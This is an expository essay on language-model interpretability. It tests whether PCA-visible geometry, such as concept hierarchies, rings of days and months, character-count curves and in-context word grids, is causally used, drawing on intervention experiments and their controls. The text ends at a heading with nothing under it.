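The first version of the paper included one test that a nonsense category should fail. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 80 per cent of its words and checked where the other 20 per cent fell. The held-out words fell close to the predicted position, and random words did not. This was good evidence that words in a WordNet category share a direction, but the first version had no comparable control for the right angles.

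Unrelated vectors in high dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal, but this doesn't fully explain the right angle between $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$. If $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ were unrelated, orthogonal and equally long, the angle between $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and the difference would be 135 degrees, a cosine of −0.71. For that angle to be 90 degrees, something must make the projection of $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ onto $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ equal to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ itself.

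Shared words alone can produce a right angle between a parent category's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's, even when the categories are meaningless. In a comment replying to the critics, Park, the paper's first author, gives the example of a child category with "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent category with these three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The child's vector has a weight of 1/3 on each of its three words, and the parent's has 1/6 on each of the six. Their dot product is $3\times\frac13\times\frac16=\frac16$. The parent's dot product with itself is also $6\times\frac1{36}=\frac16$. The dot product of the parent's vector with the child's vector minus the parent's is therefore $\frac16-\frac16=0$,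 so the right angle is exact.

Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. The revised version of *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, published at ICLR 2025, adds several. One assigns each child concept a random parent concept. Another shuffles the vectors among the words, so a word's vector no longer reflects its meaning, but every mammal word is still in the animal category. The last estimates each concept from its own random 70 per cent of words, so the parent's sample no longer includes all of the child's words.

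| Vectors | Words used for each concept | Cosine between parent and child minus parent | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | Near 0 | The reported right angle |
| Original, random parent | All | Far from 0 | High dimension alone doesn't produce it |
| Shuffled | All | Near 0 | Shared words alone do produce it |
| Shuffled | Separate 70 per cent samples | Around −0.2 | Without complete sharing, meaningless categories lose it |
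| Original | Separate 70 per cent samples | Near 0 | Real categories keep it |

The value of −0.2 is about what simple averages predict. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, sampling 70 per cent of each separately gives an expected cosine of −0.24. Real categories keep the right angle because their words have something in common, so it matters less which words are in each sample.

Park also objected to Golechha and colleagues' plot for joy and sadness, which seemed to show the two at right angles. The plot's axes came from vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, and it used no vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the vectors for joy and sadness, about ten times the typical size for random directions. Golechha and colleagues had expected opposites to have a negative cosine. That expectation is doubtful because "joy" and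 "sadness" are both emotion words and appear in similar sentences.

In the reply, Park defends the simplices less directly, describing the contribution as giving concept vectors a meaningful length, from which the shapes follow. Park also says the theory makes a more specific prediction, that each category's words gather at its corner. In practice, the words are somewhat dispersed. The published version mainly discusses polytopes, the shapes whose corners are the concept vectors, and puts the proof about simplices in an appendix. Any set of categories has a polytope by definition, so its existence isn't evidence either.

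On the right angles, then, the critics were right about the first version, and the revised one answers them.

### Learned from word statistics

An untrained unembedding matrix contains random numbers unrelated to what the words mean, so whatever survives these controls must come from training. This doesn't establish that the model has learned anything specifically about hierarchies, and Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that it need not have.

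Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fitted curve, the measure of co-occurrence falls by about 70 per cent with each step through the hierarchy. PCA turns such similarities into a tree for the same reason it turns gradual change into waves. Suppose "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each have a similarity of 1 to themselves, 0.5 to the other word in their branch and 0.1 to the words in the other branch. The pattern that gives both plants +1 and both animals −1 is an eigenvector of this table with eigenvalue $1+0.5-0.1-0.1=1.3$. The patterns that separate flower from tree, or bird from fish, have eigenvalues of $1-0.5=0.5$. PCA therefore separates plants from animals first and shows the finer divisions in later components.

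Nava and Wyart found this ordering in word vectors computed directly from co-occurrence counts, in the style of word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. They also found it in Gemma's unembedding vectors, with and without whitening. On trees sampled from WordNet, both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled ones. They then applied Park and colleagues' test to artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines were close to 0, as in Gemma, and replacing the true parents with shuffled ones moved them well away from 0.

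The shuffles in the revised paper could not have revealed this explanation, because they destroy the co-occurrence pattern along with the meaning. Vectors built from word counts keep that pattern, so they are the more informative baseline here. Nava and Wyart's theory covers only word2vec-type vectors, and they do not explain how training leads a transformer to the same arrangement.

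## Testing whether the network uses the pattern

A pattern may have no effect on the network's output even if training produced it and a probe can detect it in new data. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. If a direction has a weight near zero in all of these sums, it has almost no effect on the output, however widely the activations spread along it. Training can also leave behind patterns that the network once used but no longer does. To find out whether the network uses a pattern, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations, then let the network finish its calculation and compare the new output with a prediction.

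### Removing, moving and replacing

Removal is the simplest intervention. For a PCA plot, the researcher takes the two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ that form the axes and sets each activation's position along them to that of the average activation $\mu$:

$$x'=x-\big(v_1\cdot(x-\mu)\big)v_1-\big(v_2\cdot(x-\mu)\big)v_2$$

If the animal classifier still labels 95 per cent of photographs correctly after the plane's directions are removed, it either did not use them or has the same information elsewhere. If accuracy drops, the classifier did use those directions, but perhaps for some other property that shares them. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot do not correspond to directions in the full space, so they cannot be removed in this way. The researcher can instead remove the direction between the two groups' averages, or one found by a linear probe.

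Steering moves an activation along the pattern. Adding the land average minus the water average moves a typical duck activation to where the activations for land animals usually lie. The researcher writes down beforehand what should happen, for example that "horse" and "deer" become more likely and "seal" less likely. A changed answer alone doesn't show that the network uses the pattern, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the answer.

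Replacement, often called activation patching, copies part of the activation for one input into the activation for another. If the columns of $V$ are the two directions of the plane, then

$$x'_{\text{duck}}=x_{\text{duck}}+VV^{\top}(x_{\text{horse}}-x_{\text{duck}})$$

gives the duck photograph the horse's position in the plane and leaves everything else alone. The copied values did occur for a real input, although the combination may never occur.

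All three interventions need controls. A common control for removal is to remove random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, but this is weak because random subspaces usually contain much less of the variance. If the axes of a PCA plot explain 8 and 4 per cent of the variance, removing them removes 12 per cent, whereas removing a random plane in 512 dimensions removes only about 0.4 per cent on average. A fairer test also compares the result with removing other principal components that have similar variance. For steering, the control is to push the activations the same distance in random directions.

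The changed activations should also stay within the normal range. The researcher can compare each one's distance from its nearest real activations with the usual distance between real neighbours. If a changed activation is several times as far away, a strange output may only show that the network fails on activations it never normally produces.

### How researchers found the rings of days and months

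The rings in language models are a good test case because much of the original interpretation survived testing. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found them with sparse autoencoders. It grouped similar autoencoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the result. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. The circle was usually in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active.

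A two-dimensional pattern may be two unrelated one-dimensional features plotted against each other, so the experimenters ran two tests. The first measures how much knowing a point's position on one axis narrows down its position on the other, and takes the lowest value over all rotations of the axes. This value is near zero for independent features but stays high for a circle, since a point at the far right has to be at middle height. The second test looks for features that are never active together, which would put many points in a narrow band along some line. No narrow band contains most of a circle. The three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score that combined both tests.

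These tests concern only the shape, and GPT-2's rings do well on them. Yet GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better, so the experimenters intervened on these models. Mistral answered 31 questions about days and 125 about months correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The experimenters fitted a map from the top five principal components of the activations at the starting day's word to positions on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. For the question "two days from Monday", moving the activation to Friday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday.

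In the early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's afterward. Using the plane that the autoencoder had found gave a difference of 2.01 at layer 8 and 2.32 at layer 6, where the map fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect.

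The ring intervention usually beat replacing the top five components, but that comparison favours the ring. Replacing five components leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so it may still contain information about the original day, while the ring intervention averages out everything outside the ring.

The experiments are good evidence that later layers read the day from this plane. They don't show that the model calculates by moving around the ring, because any arrangement of seven points that later layers could tell apart would give the same results.

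### Adding months as ordinary numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B gets from "six months after August" to February. The model could move six places around the ring of months, or it could treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February. Sums of 3 and 15 are different numbers, even though they correspond to the same position on a ring of twelve months.

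Feucht and colleagues looked at the last token of the question and trained a search procedure to find small subspaces in which replacing the activations had the expected effect. The results suggested that layer 18 is where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. They then copied activations between different kinds of question.

Copying the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Such transfers worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into a sum, made the model output 14 or, oddly, 114. Over 60 per cent of these transfers gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but 63 per cent of transfers from such questions produced the correct sum,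 which is 30 in this example. A position on a ring of twelve could not be enough to produce that answer, because 30 and 6 fall at the same point on the ring.

Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons (single units) in layer 18 that do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

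These neurons do write to circles, but the circles represent remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. Steering along them changed the answers as predicted, but only at ten times their normal radius. At the last token, the answers formed a ring in calendar order only in layers 22 to 25, after the network had done the addition.

I don't think this contradicts the earlier interventions. They changed the model's representation of the day at the word naming it, before the addition, and a model that adds ordinary numbers still has to get the starting day from somewhere. The stronger claim, that the model does its arithmetic on the ring of days or months, fails for Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral may work differently, and they tested only questions that count forwards.

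### Moving along the ring

Many of the same researchers got a more favourable result for the ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven possible answers at layer 28 of the same 32-layer model. They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

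The most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs deviated from those the model produces without intervention. For days, the deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. The straight line crosses the middle of the ring, where the model has few activations, so these results also show what can happen when an intervention pushes activations outside their normal range.

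*Spokes, not a Ring* argues that moving activations around the ring at layer 28 doesn't show that the ring is continuous, because that layer is so close to the output that a change there almost directly changes the answer. When the paper's experiment moved activations around the ring at layer 2 instead, the output hardly changed near each day's position and changed rapidly between days.

They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work suggests that this sensitivity is low around natural activations, so it is another check on the normal range. The sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day. But they caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that the scores for the day names explain a large part of the pattern.

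The time-of-day experiment in *Spokes, not a Ring* has better controls. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday on the ring, which suggests that the gaps between days represent hours. *Spokes, not a Ring* also found such shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused similar shifts.

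The experimenters then steered the model on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway to the next or previous day on the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random push of the same length had a similarly small effect. A push of that length along the part of the early–late difference outside the ring's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore predicted the time using a direction outside the plotted plane, not the shift visible on the ring.

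### The same circle in two different algorithms

A circle can also be essential to a calculation without showing what the calculation is. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, so that 0 follows 58. One network had the usual attention, and the other had attention fixed at a constant. PCA plots of the vectors for the 59 input numbers showed circles in both.

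The network with ordinary attention adds angles, as you could to add hours on a twelve-hour clock. There, 2 is at 60 degrees and 4 is at 120, so their sum is at 180 degrees, the position of 6.

The other network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. If $w$ is the angle between successive numbers, the point halfway between $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

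The halfway point between two numbers lies on a line through the centre that depends only on their sum. For example, 2 and 4 have the same sum as 1 and 5, and both halfway points are at 90 degrees, the first 0.87 from the centre and the second 0.5. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the point is in, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. It fails for opposite numbers because their halfway point is the centre whatever their sum, as with 1 and 7, which sum to 8, and 2 and 8, which sum to 10.

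Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test by removing everything from the input vectors except one circle. The pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The pizza formula also explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the pizza network's output scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

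Plots of the pizza network showed six circles, but three of them could have misled a viewer about what the network relied on. The network reached 99.7 per cent accuracy using only the other three, and just 16.7 per cent using only these. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network formed these three early in training to compensate for the opposite pairs, and later stopped relying on them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial clues about it. This account is compatible with the distinction between clocks and pizzas because the two describe the networks at different levels of detail. A researcher still needs to know whether a network is a clock or a pizza to predict which sums it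 will get wrong when only one circle is left.

### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are already on the current line. A linear probe predicted this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest that the counts lie along a straight line in the full activation space.

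Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. Plots of the first three components showed a curve like a helix, and plots of the next three showed a more complicated twist.

They then removed the subspace spanned by the leading components from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Removing a random subspace of equal dimension did not have this effect, but that subspace probably contained far less variance, which could explain why removing it did less damage. I find it more convincing that the damage from removing the leading components was limited to line breaks.

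The researchers also changed the count in the network's activations directly, using a text whose last line had 42 characters and whose next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for a different count. Doing this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough. This test used only one text, but the removal test used many.

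The model's weights suggest why a curve is useful. Some attention components rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, with a small offset that makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. Numbers along a single straight line can be stretched or shifted but not rotated in this way.

The curve also has ripples. Neighbouring counts have similar average activations, but as counts get farther apart, the cosine between their average activations becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this follows from fitting a sharply bending curve into few dimensions.

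Suppose the counts form a circle, to avoid the complication of the two ends, and each should resemble only its closest neighbours. With 150 dimensions, this is easy. Keeping only the top five components leaves a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves, as in the PCA of any pattern whose similarities depend only on distance. If all five have about equal weight, the cosine between two points at an angle $\theta$ is

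$$\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5}$$

This falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches about −0.25 at 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues got similar ripples by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled the rest. Two distant counts can therefore appear close together in the plot without having anything in common.

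T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly replicated the study in open-weight models. Several Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models had smooth curves ordered by count, and the top three components explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the averages. The layer where the count was easiest to read came later than in Claude and ranged from the 3rd to the 18th.

T-Tech also fitted a steady rotation to the curve in the first two components and found that one full turn takes about 155 characters in the stronger models, close to the line width of 150. This match is weak evidence of a learned cycle, because Llama's curve turns through about four fifths of a circle over the 150 positions, and PCA can produce an arch that goes roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way around its centre from gradual change alone.

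The replication included no interventions, so it can't confirm that these models use the curve. A probe is no substitute, because its score may not reflect how well a model does the task. The best probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.744 in Pythia-160M and 0.724 in the larger Pythia-410M, but the smaller model predicted 36 per cent of the line breaks correctly and the larger one 64 per cent.

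## A worked dispute over a word grid in a language model

Since 2025, several groups have tested one PCA plot of 16 words, and they still disagree about what it means. In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. (This Park is not the one in the Gemma dispute.) A program took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a word directly above, below, left or right of the current one, and listed the words it visited. The language model Llama-3.1-8B received only this list and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word counted as correct.

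Park and colleagues recorded the activations at layer 26 of 32 and averaged them for each word over the most recent 50 words of the list. They ran PCA on the 16 averages. As the list grew, the 16 dots formed the grid, although the model had seen only a list. When the words were arranged on a ring or a hexagonal lattice instead, the dots formed that shape.

### What the grid was supposed to explain

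To measure the pattern without PCA, Park and colleagues computed the Dirichlet energy of the class means:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the class mean of word $i$ in the full space, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar class means. It would also be low if all 16 means were the same, so they repeated the measurement after standardising the activations and got similar but noisier curves.

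They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours. In all five models they tested, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this "allows the model to perform well" on the task.

They also considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies whatever followed the current word earlier in the list. A perfect copier is right as soon as the current word has appeared once before. With 25 words on the grid, it would be about 87 per cent accurate after 50 words. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly, which rules out a perfect copier but not one that becomes reliable only after many repetitions. The timing is also weak evidence, since more repetitions could lower the energy and raise the accuracy independently.

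### Copying the word that came next

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track, Arditi (2026) argues that Llama does copy, using a well-known mechanism called an induction circuit. The circuit combines two kinds of attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activation. When "apple" comes up again, induction heads use this information to find words that came right after "apple" earlier and copy one of them, perhaps "bird". Successive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so a copied word is always a valid answer.

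To find these heads, Arditi ran Llama on random sequences that repeat and ranked its 1,024 heads by how strongly they attend to the positions each role requires. Arditi then switched off the top heads of each kind by setting their outputs to zero.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy with a long list |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
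| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Guessing among the 16 words would give 0.19, because a word on this grid has three neighbours on average.

Turning off the top 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the PCA plot still showed the grid, so the grid isn't enough for good predictions. When the top 32 previous-token heads were turned off instead, accuracy also fell and the grid disappeared. Arditi concludes that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads, which the copying circuit needs anyway.

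The experiment doesn't show that the model can do without the grid. To show that, someone would have to remove the grid while leaving the heads intact, and find that accuracy stays high.

### Why mixing neighbours draws the graph

A previous-token head mixes information about the previous word into each word's activation. In a random walk on the grid, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a word's activation, averaged over many occurrences, includes information about all its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, one per word. PCA of these vectors showed a shapeless cloud. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed a clear 4 by 4 grid.

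A ring makes it possible to calculate the effect exactly. Take 16 vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{16}$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another, as random vectors in 4,096 dimensions nearly are. Put the words on a ring and mix once:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\tfrac12\left(e_{i-1}+e_{i+1}\right)$$

Before mixing, the dot product of any two different vectors is 0. After mixing, it is 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two steps apart and 0 for all others, while each vector's dot product with itself is 1.5. Similarity depends only on the number of steps around the ring and falls as that number grows. As with the days of the week, PCA then gives a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle around the ring, and plotted together they form a circle.

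Like smoothing, the mixing favours slow waves. It nearly doubles a wave with one cycle, but in the fastest wave, which alternates between plus and minus, the neighbours cancel the word completely. A component with $k$ cycles ends up with a variance proportional to

$$\left(1+\cos\frac{2\pi k}{16}\right)^2$$

This is 3.70 for one cycle, 2.91 for two, 1 for four and 0 for eight. The values for the 15 components add up to 20, and two components have one cycle, so the top two account for $2\times3.70/20$, or 37 per cent, of the variance. Before mixing, all 15 components had equal variance, so any two accounted for $2/15$, or 13 per cent.

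Mixing also reduces the energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the 16 neighbouring pairs, from 32 to 16. Each squared distance falls from 2 to 1, even though the vectors get longer. So we can't tell from the plot or the energy whether a model has learned a map or just adds a little of the previous word's vector to each word's vector.

### What the averages hide

Each dot in the plot is an average, and the model never computes with these averages. At any one position, the previous-token heads add information about only the word just before it. Arditi projected the last 200 individual activations onto the axes found from these averages. Activations for "math" formed separate clusters depending on the previous word. Those after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and those after "egg" between the averages for "egg" and "math".

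Averaging also changes the share of variance that a plane explains. In the ring example, an individual activation is $e_i$ plus the vector of one neighbour. The plane that explains 37 per cent of the variance of the averages explains only 27 per cent of the variance of individual activations. The difference is probably much larger in a real model, where activations also vary for many other reasons. Averaging over 50 occurrences cuts the variance of unrelated noise to a fiftieth, so a shift too small to notice in single activations can dominate a plot of class means.

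With few classes, the top two components account for a large share of the variance even if there is no pattern. Sixteen averages have at most 15 components, so the top two always account for at least 13 per cent. For the seven days of the week, the minimum is a third.

Neighbouring words on the grid also tend to occur close together in the walk. If activations drift slowly as the list gets longer, neighbours' averages will share some of that drift and move closer together without any mixing. Collecting occurrences from many separate walks reduces this problem. Park and colleagues used 16 walks, each starting from a different word, mainly to make sure that every word appeared. For any plot of class means, it helps to show the individual activations on the same axes and to give the explained variance for both.

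### Why the grid appears late

Arditi lists several limits of the mixing model. A real attention head multiplies the previous word's activation by a matrix that discards most of the dimensions before adding it, whereas the mixing model adds it unchanged. The language model has 32 layers that keep transforming the activations, whereas the calculation mixes fixed vectors once. The experiments cover only the 4 by 4 grid.

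The most serious limit of this explanation is that, if mixing with the previous word were the whole cause, the grid should appear sooner. Previous-token heads work from the start of the list, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. The averaging can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 words, and later class means therefore didn't include more occurrences than earlier ones. So something in the activations must change as the list grows.

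Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible explanation, which Arditi also mentions. In their simplified transformer, a position can attend to all earlier occurrences of the current word and of its neighbours, and each layer repeats the mixing. In the ring example, three rounds of mixing raise the share of the top two components from 37 to 61 per cent. In the theory, each word's activation approaches a fixed value as the list grows, and the bound on its remaining deviation halves each time the list quadruples in length. The neighbour averages are therefore unreliable early in the list.

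Yang and colleagues took the attention pattern as given instead of deriving it from the model's weights. The kinds of attention they assume account for over 70 per cent of attention links in real models. They also explain why the edges of the grid look squeezed in the original plot. A walk visits the central words more often, so attention gives them more weight in the mixture.

Yang and Tanaka helped write the original paper, which suggested that the model internally minimises the energy. The later theory treats the falling energy as a result of repeated mixing. In their measurements on Llama, the total energy fell from layer to layer while the energy of the slowest waves rose, which is hard to explain if the model is simply minimising energy.

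### Moving and removing the plotted plane

Two experiments suggest that this by-product still affects the output. In an appendix, Park and colleagues changed the last word's activation along the top two components so that its position in the plane matched another word's. The model's most likely next word was then a neighbour of that other word in 57 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent without a change and 16 per cent with a random vector. Using three components raised the first figure to 68 per cent. They describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete.

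As with the ring of days, the result doesn't show that the model uses the plane as a map. A word's position in the plane partly identifies it, so the change may simply make the activations for "apple" more like those for "sand", causing the induction heads to retrieve what followed "sand".

In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) replicated the grid and removed a three-dimensional subspace fitted to the plotted planes. Over ten lists with the same words in the same places, this cut accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 89.7 per cent, though this is a weak control.

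Ransome then combined removing the subspace with switching off heads. Switching off the top 32 "copy heads" reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to chance. With only the top two heads off, the combined loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. The subspace therefore seems to contain something that doesn't come from those two heads. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the heads help, which directly challenges the view that it is only a by-product.

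Another of Ransome's results fits the mixing explanation better. Different walks over the same arrangement of words gave nearly the same plane in the full space, but rearranging the same words gave planes that barely overlapped. Mixing predicts this because the plane's directions are combinations of the words' own vectors, and the combinations depend on which words are neighbors. The result also makes a general-purpose map less likely, since later layers have fixed weights and it would be hard for them to extract "one step to the right" from a plane whose directions change with every arrangement.

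### A reply with two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying can't be the full explanation. They gave Llama lists that alternated every 100 words between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the lists contained equal amounts of each graph, PCA showed both shapes, which they describe as lying in "orthogonal subspaces". They argue that a copying circuit would produce one blended representation.

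Principal components are always at right angles to each other, so finding the two shapes in orthogonal components is no evidence of anything. The remaining question is whether mixing could produce two shapes at all, and a small calculation shows that it can. Number the 16 words from 0 to 15. One ring joins each word to the next, and a second ring joins each word to the one three places on, so it runs 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 2 and so on. Let a word's predecessors come equally from both rings:

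$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\tfrac14\left(e_{i-1}+e_{i+1}+e_{i-3}+e_{i+3}\right)$$

The top two components then hold 34 per cent of the variance and show the first ring in perfect order. The next two hold 20 per cent and do the same for the second ring. So a blend of two graphs can look like two separate structures. Park and colleagues had found something similar when they put the days of the week in a scrambled order on a new ring. The top two components kept the calendar order, and the third and fourth showed the new one. The ring calculation doesn't prove that mixing produced the published plots, because a grid and a ring don't fit together as neatly as two rings.

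*Belief or Circuitry?* uses a normalised energy in which lower values mean more graph structure, and reports 0.785 for short lists and 0.828 ± 0.076 for lists of 1,400 words. The energy rose slightly, by less than its stated uncertainty, yet the paper takes this as support for a geometry that develops along with the accuracy, which should make the energy fall. The same measure would be 1.07 for 16 unrelated vectors on a ring and 0.40 after one round of mixing.

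Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model needs more context to settle on the grid than on the ring. They attribute this to a preference for simpler structures. A copier would also need more context for the grid, because the grid has 48 possible word-to-next-word transitions to observe and the ring has only 32.

Their interventions are more informative. They took pairs of lists that end in the same word, one from a grid and one from a ring, and copied the final word's activation from the grid list into the ring list. A score of 0 means the model favours ring neighbours as it did before the copy, and a score of 1 means it favours grid neighbours as strongly as it does in the grid list. Over 200 pairs, the score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

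The transplant at layer 30 largely copies an answer, as with the ring of days at layer 28. Induction heads could already have produced that answer in the grid list.

To rule out copied transitions, they separately tested "held-out" grid neighbours, pairs of words that had never occurred together in the ring list. At layer 30 the transplant favoured these as well. However, those pairs were absent only from the ring list. The transplanted activation came from the grid list, where a walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the 24 links about 58 times. A stronger test would use pairs that appear in neither list, preferably with short lists, because after hundreds of words without a crossing, even a model that performs the task perfectly should assign a low probability to the link existing.

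Steering gave the cleanest result. They averaged the final activations over 1,000 grid lists, subtracted the average over 1,000 ring lists, and added five times the difference to new ring lists. This moved the model 45 per cent of the way to the grid preference. A random vector of the same length moved it 2 per cent, and a vector computed from shuffled grid and ring labels moved it about −1 per cent. Reversing the vector moved the preference the other way. The model seems to have a usable signal for which kind of graph it is on. But this signal is a difference between two averages over many final words, and nobody has shown that it is related to the grid-shaped arrangement in the plot.

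Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and structural inference operate together. They may be right, but a copying circuit could have produced most of their evidence apart from the steering results.

### When copying isn't enough

A more decisive test is to give the model a task that requires the map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" for a given context if it can be read from the activations but plays no causal role in the response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, all of which developed the expected geometry.

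First, they changed only where the walk appeared. The model reliably named a valid neighbour when it had to continue the walk directly, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and it had to answer after a few formatting tokens. The energy and a related measure were about equally good in both cases, so the geometry was still there. One would expect this drop in accuracy if the model relied on a copying circuit, which looks up whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, because the current token was now a formatting token instead of the last word of the walk.

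In the second task, the walk came before examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. Those pairs never occur next to each other in a walk, so the models couldn't find the answer by copying. On the 4 by 4 grid, they got about 40 per cent right. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so those models could learn the rule itself. The words' activations were also less grid-like in the examples than in the walk, so the map may have been partly missing where the models had to use it.

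In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) then improved accuracy on this kind of task in nine models from seven families by putting up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, rule examples and answer, with different words on the nodes. Park, the first author of the original grid paper, is a co-author. In the Qwen3 models that they examined closely, a probe identified neighbouring words equally well with and without demonstrations, and the energy hardly changed either.

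Demonstrations changed where the information lay in the full space and how much it mattered. Probes trained on activations with demonstrations failed on activations without them. Removing the directions that the probes used did more damage, relative to removing random directions, when there were demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues point out that the random control doesn't rule out similar damage from removing other directions that matter for the task. Still, a model can apparently have an equally clear grid in two situations and rely on it much more in one of them.

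### Which of the four claims stands

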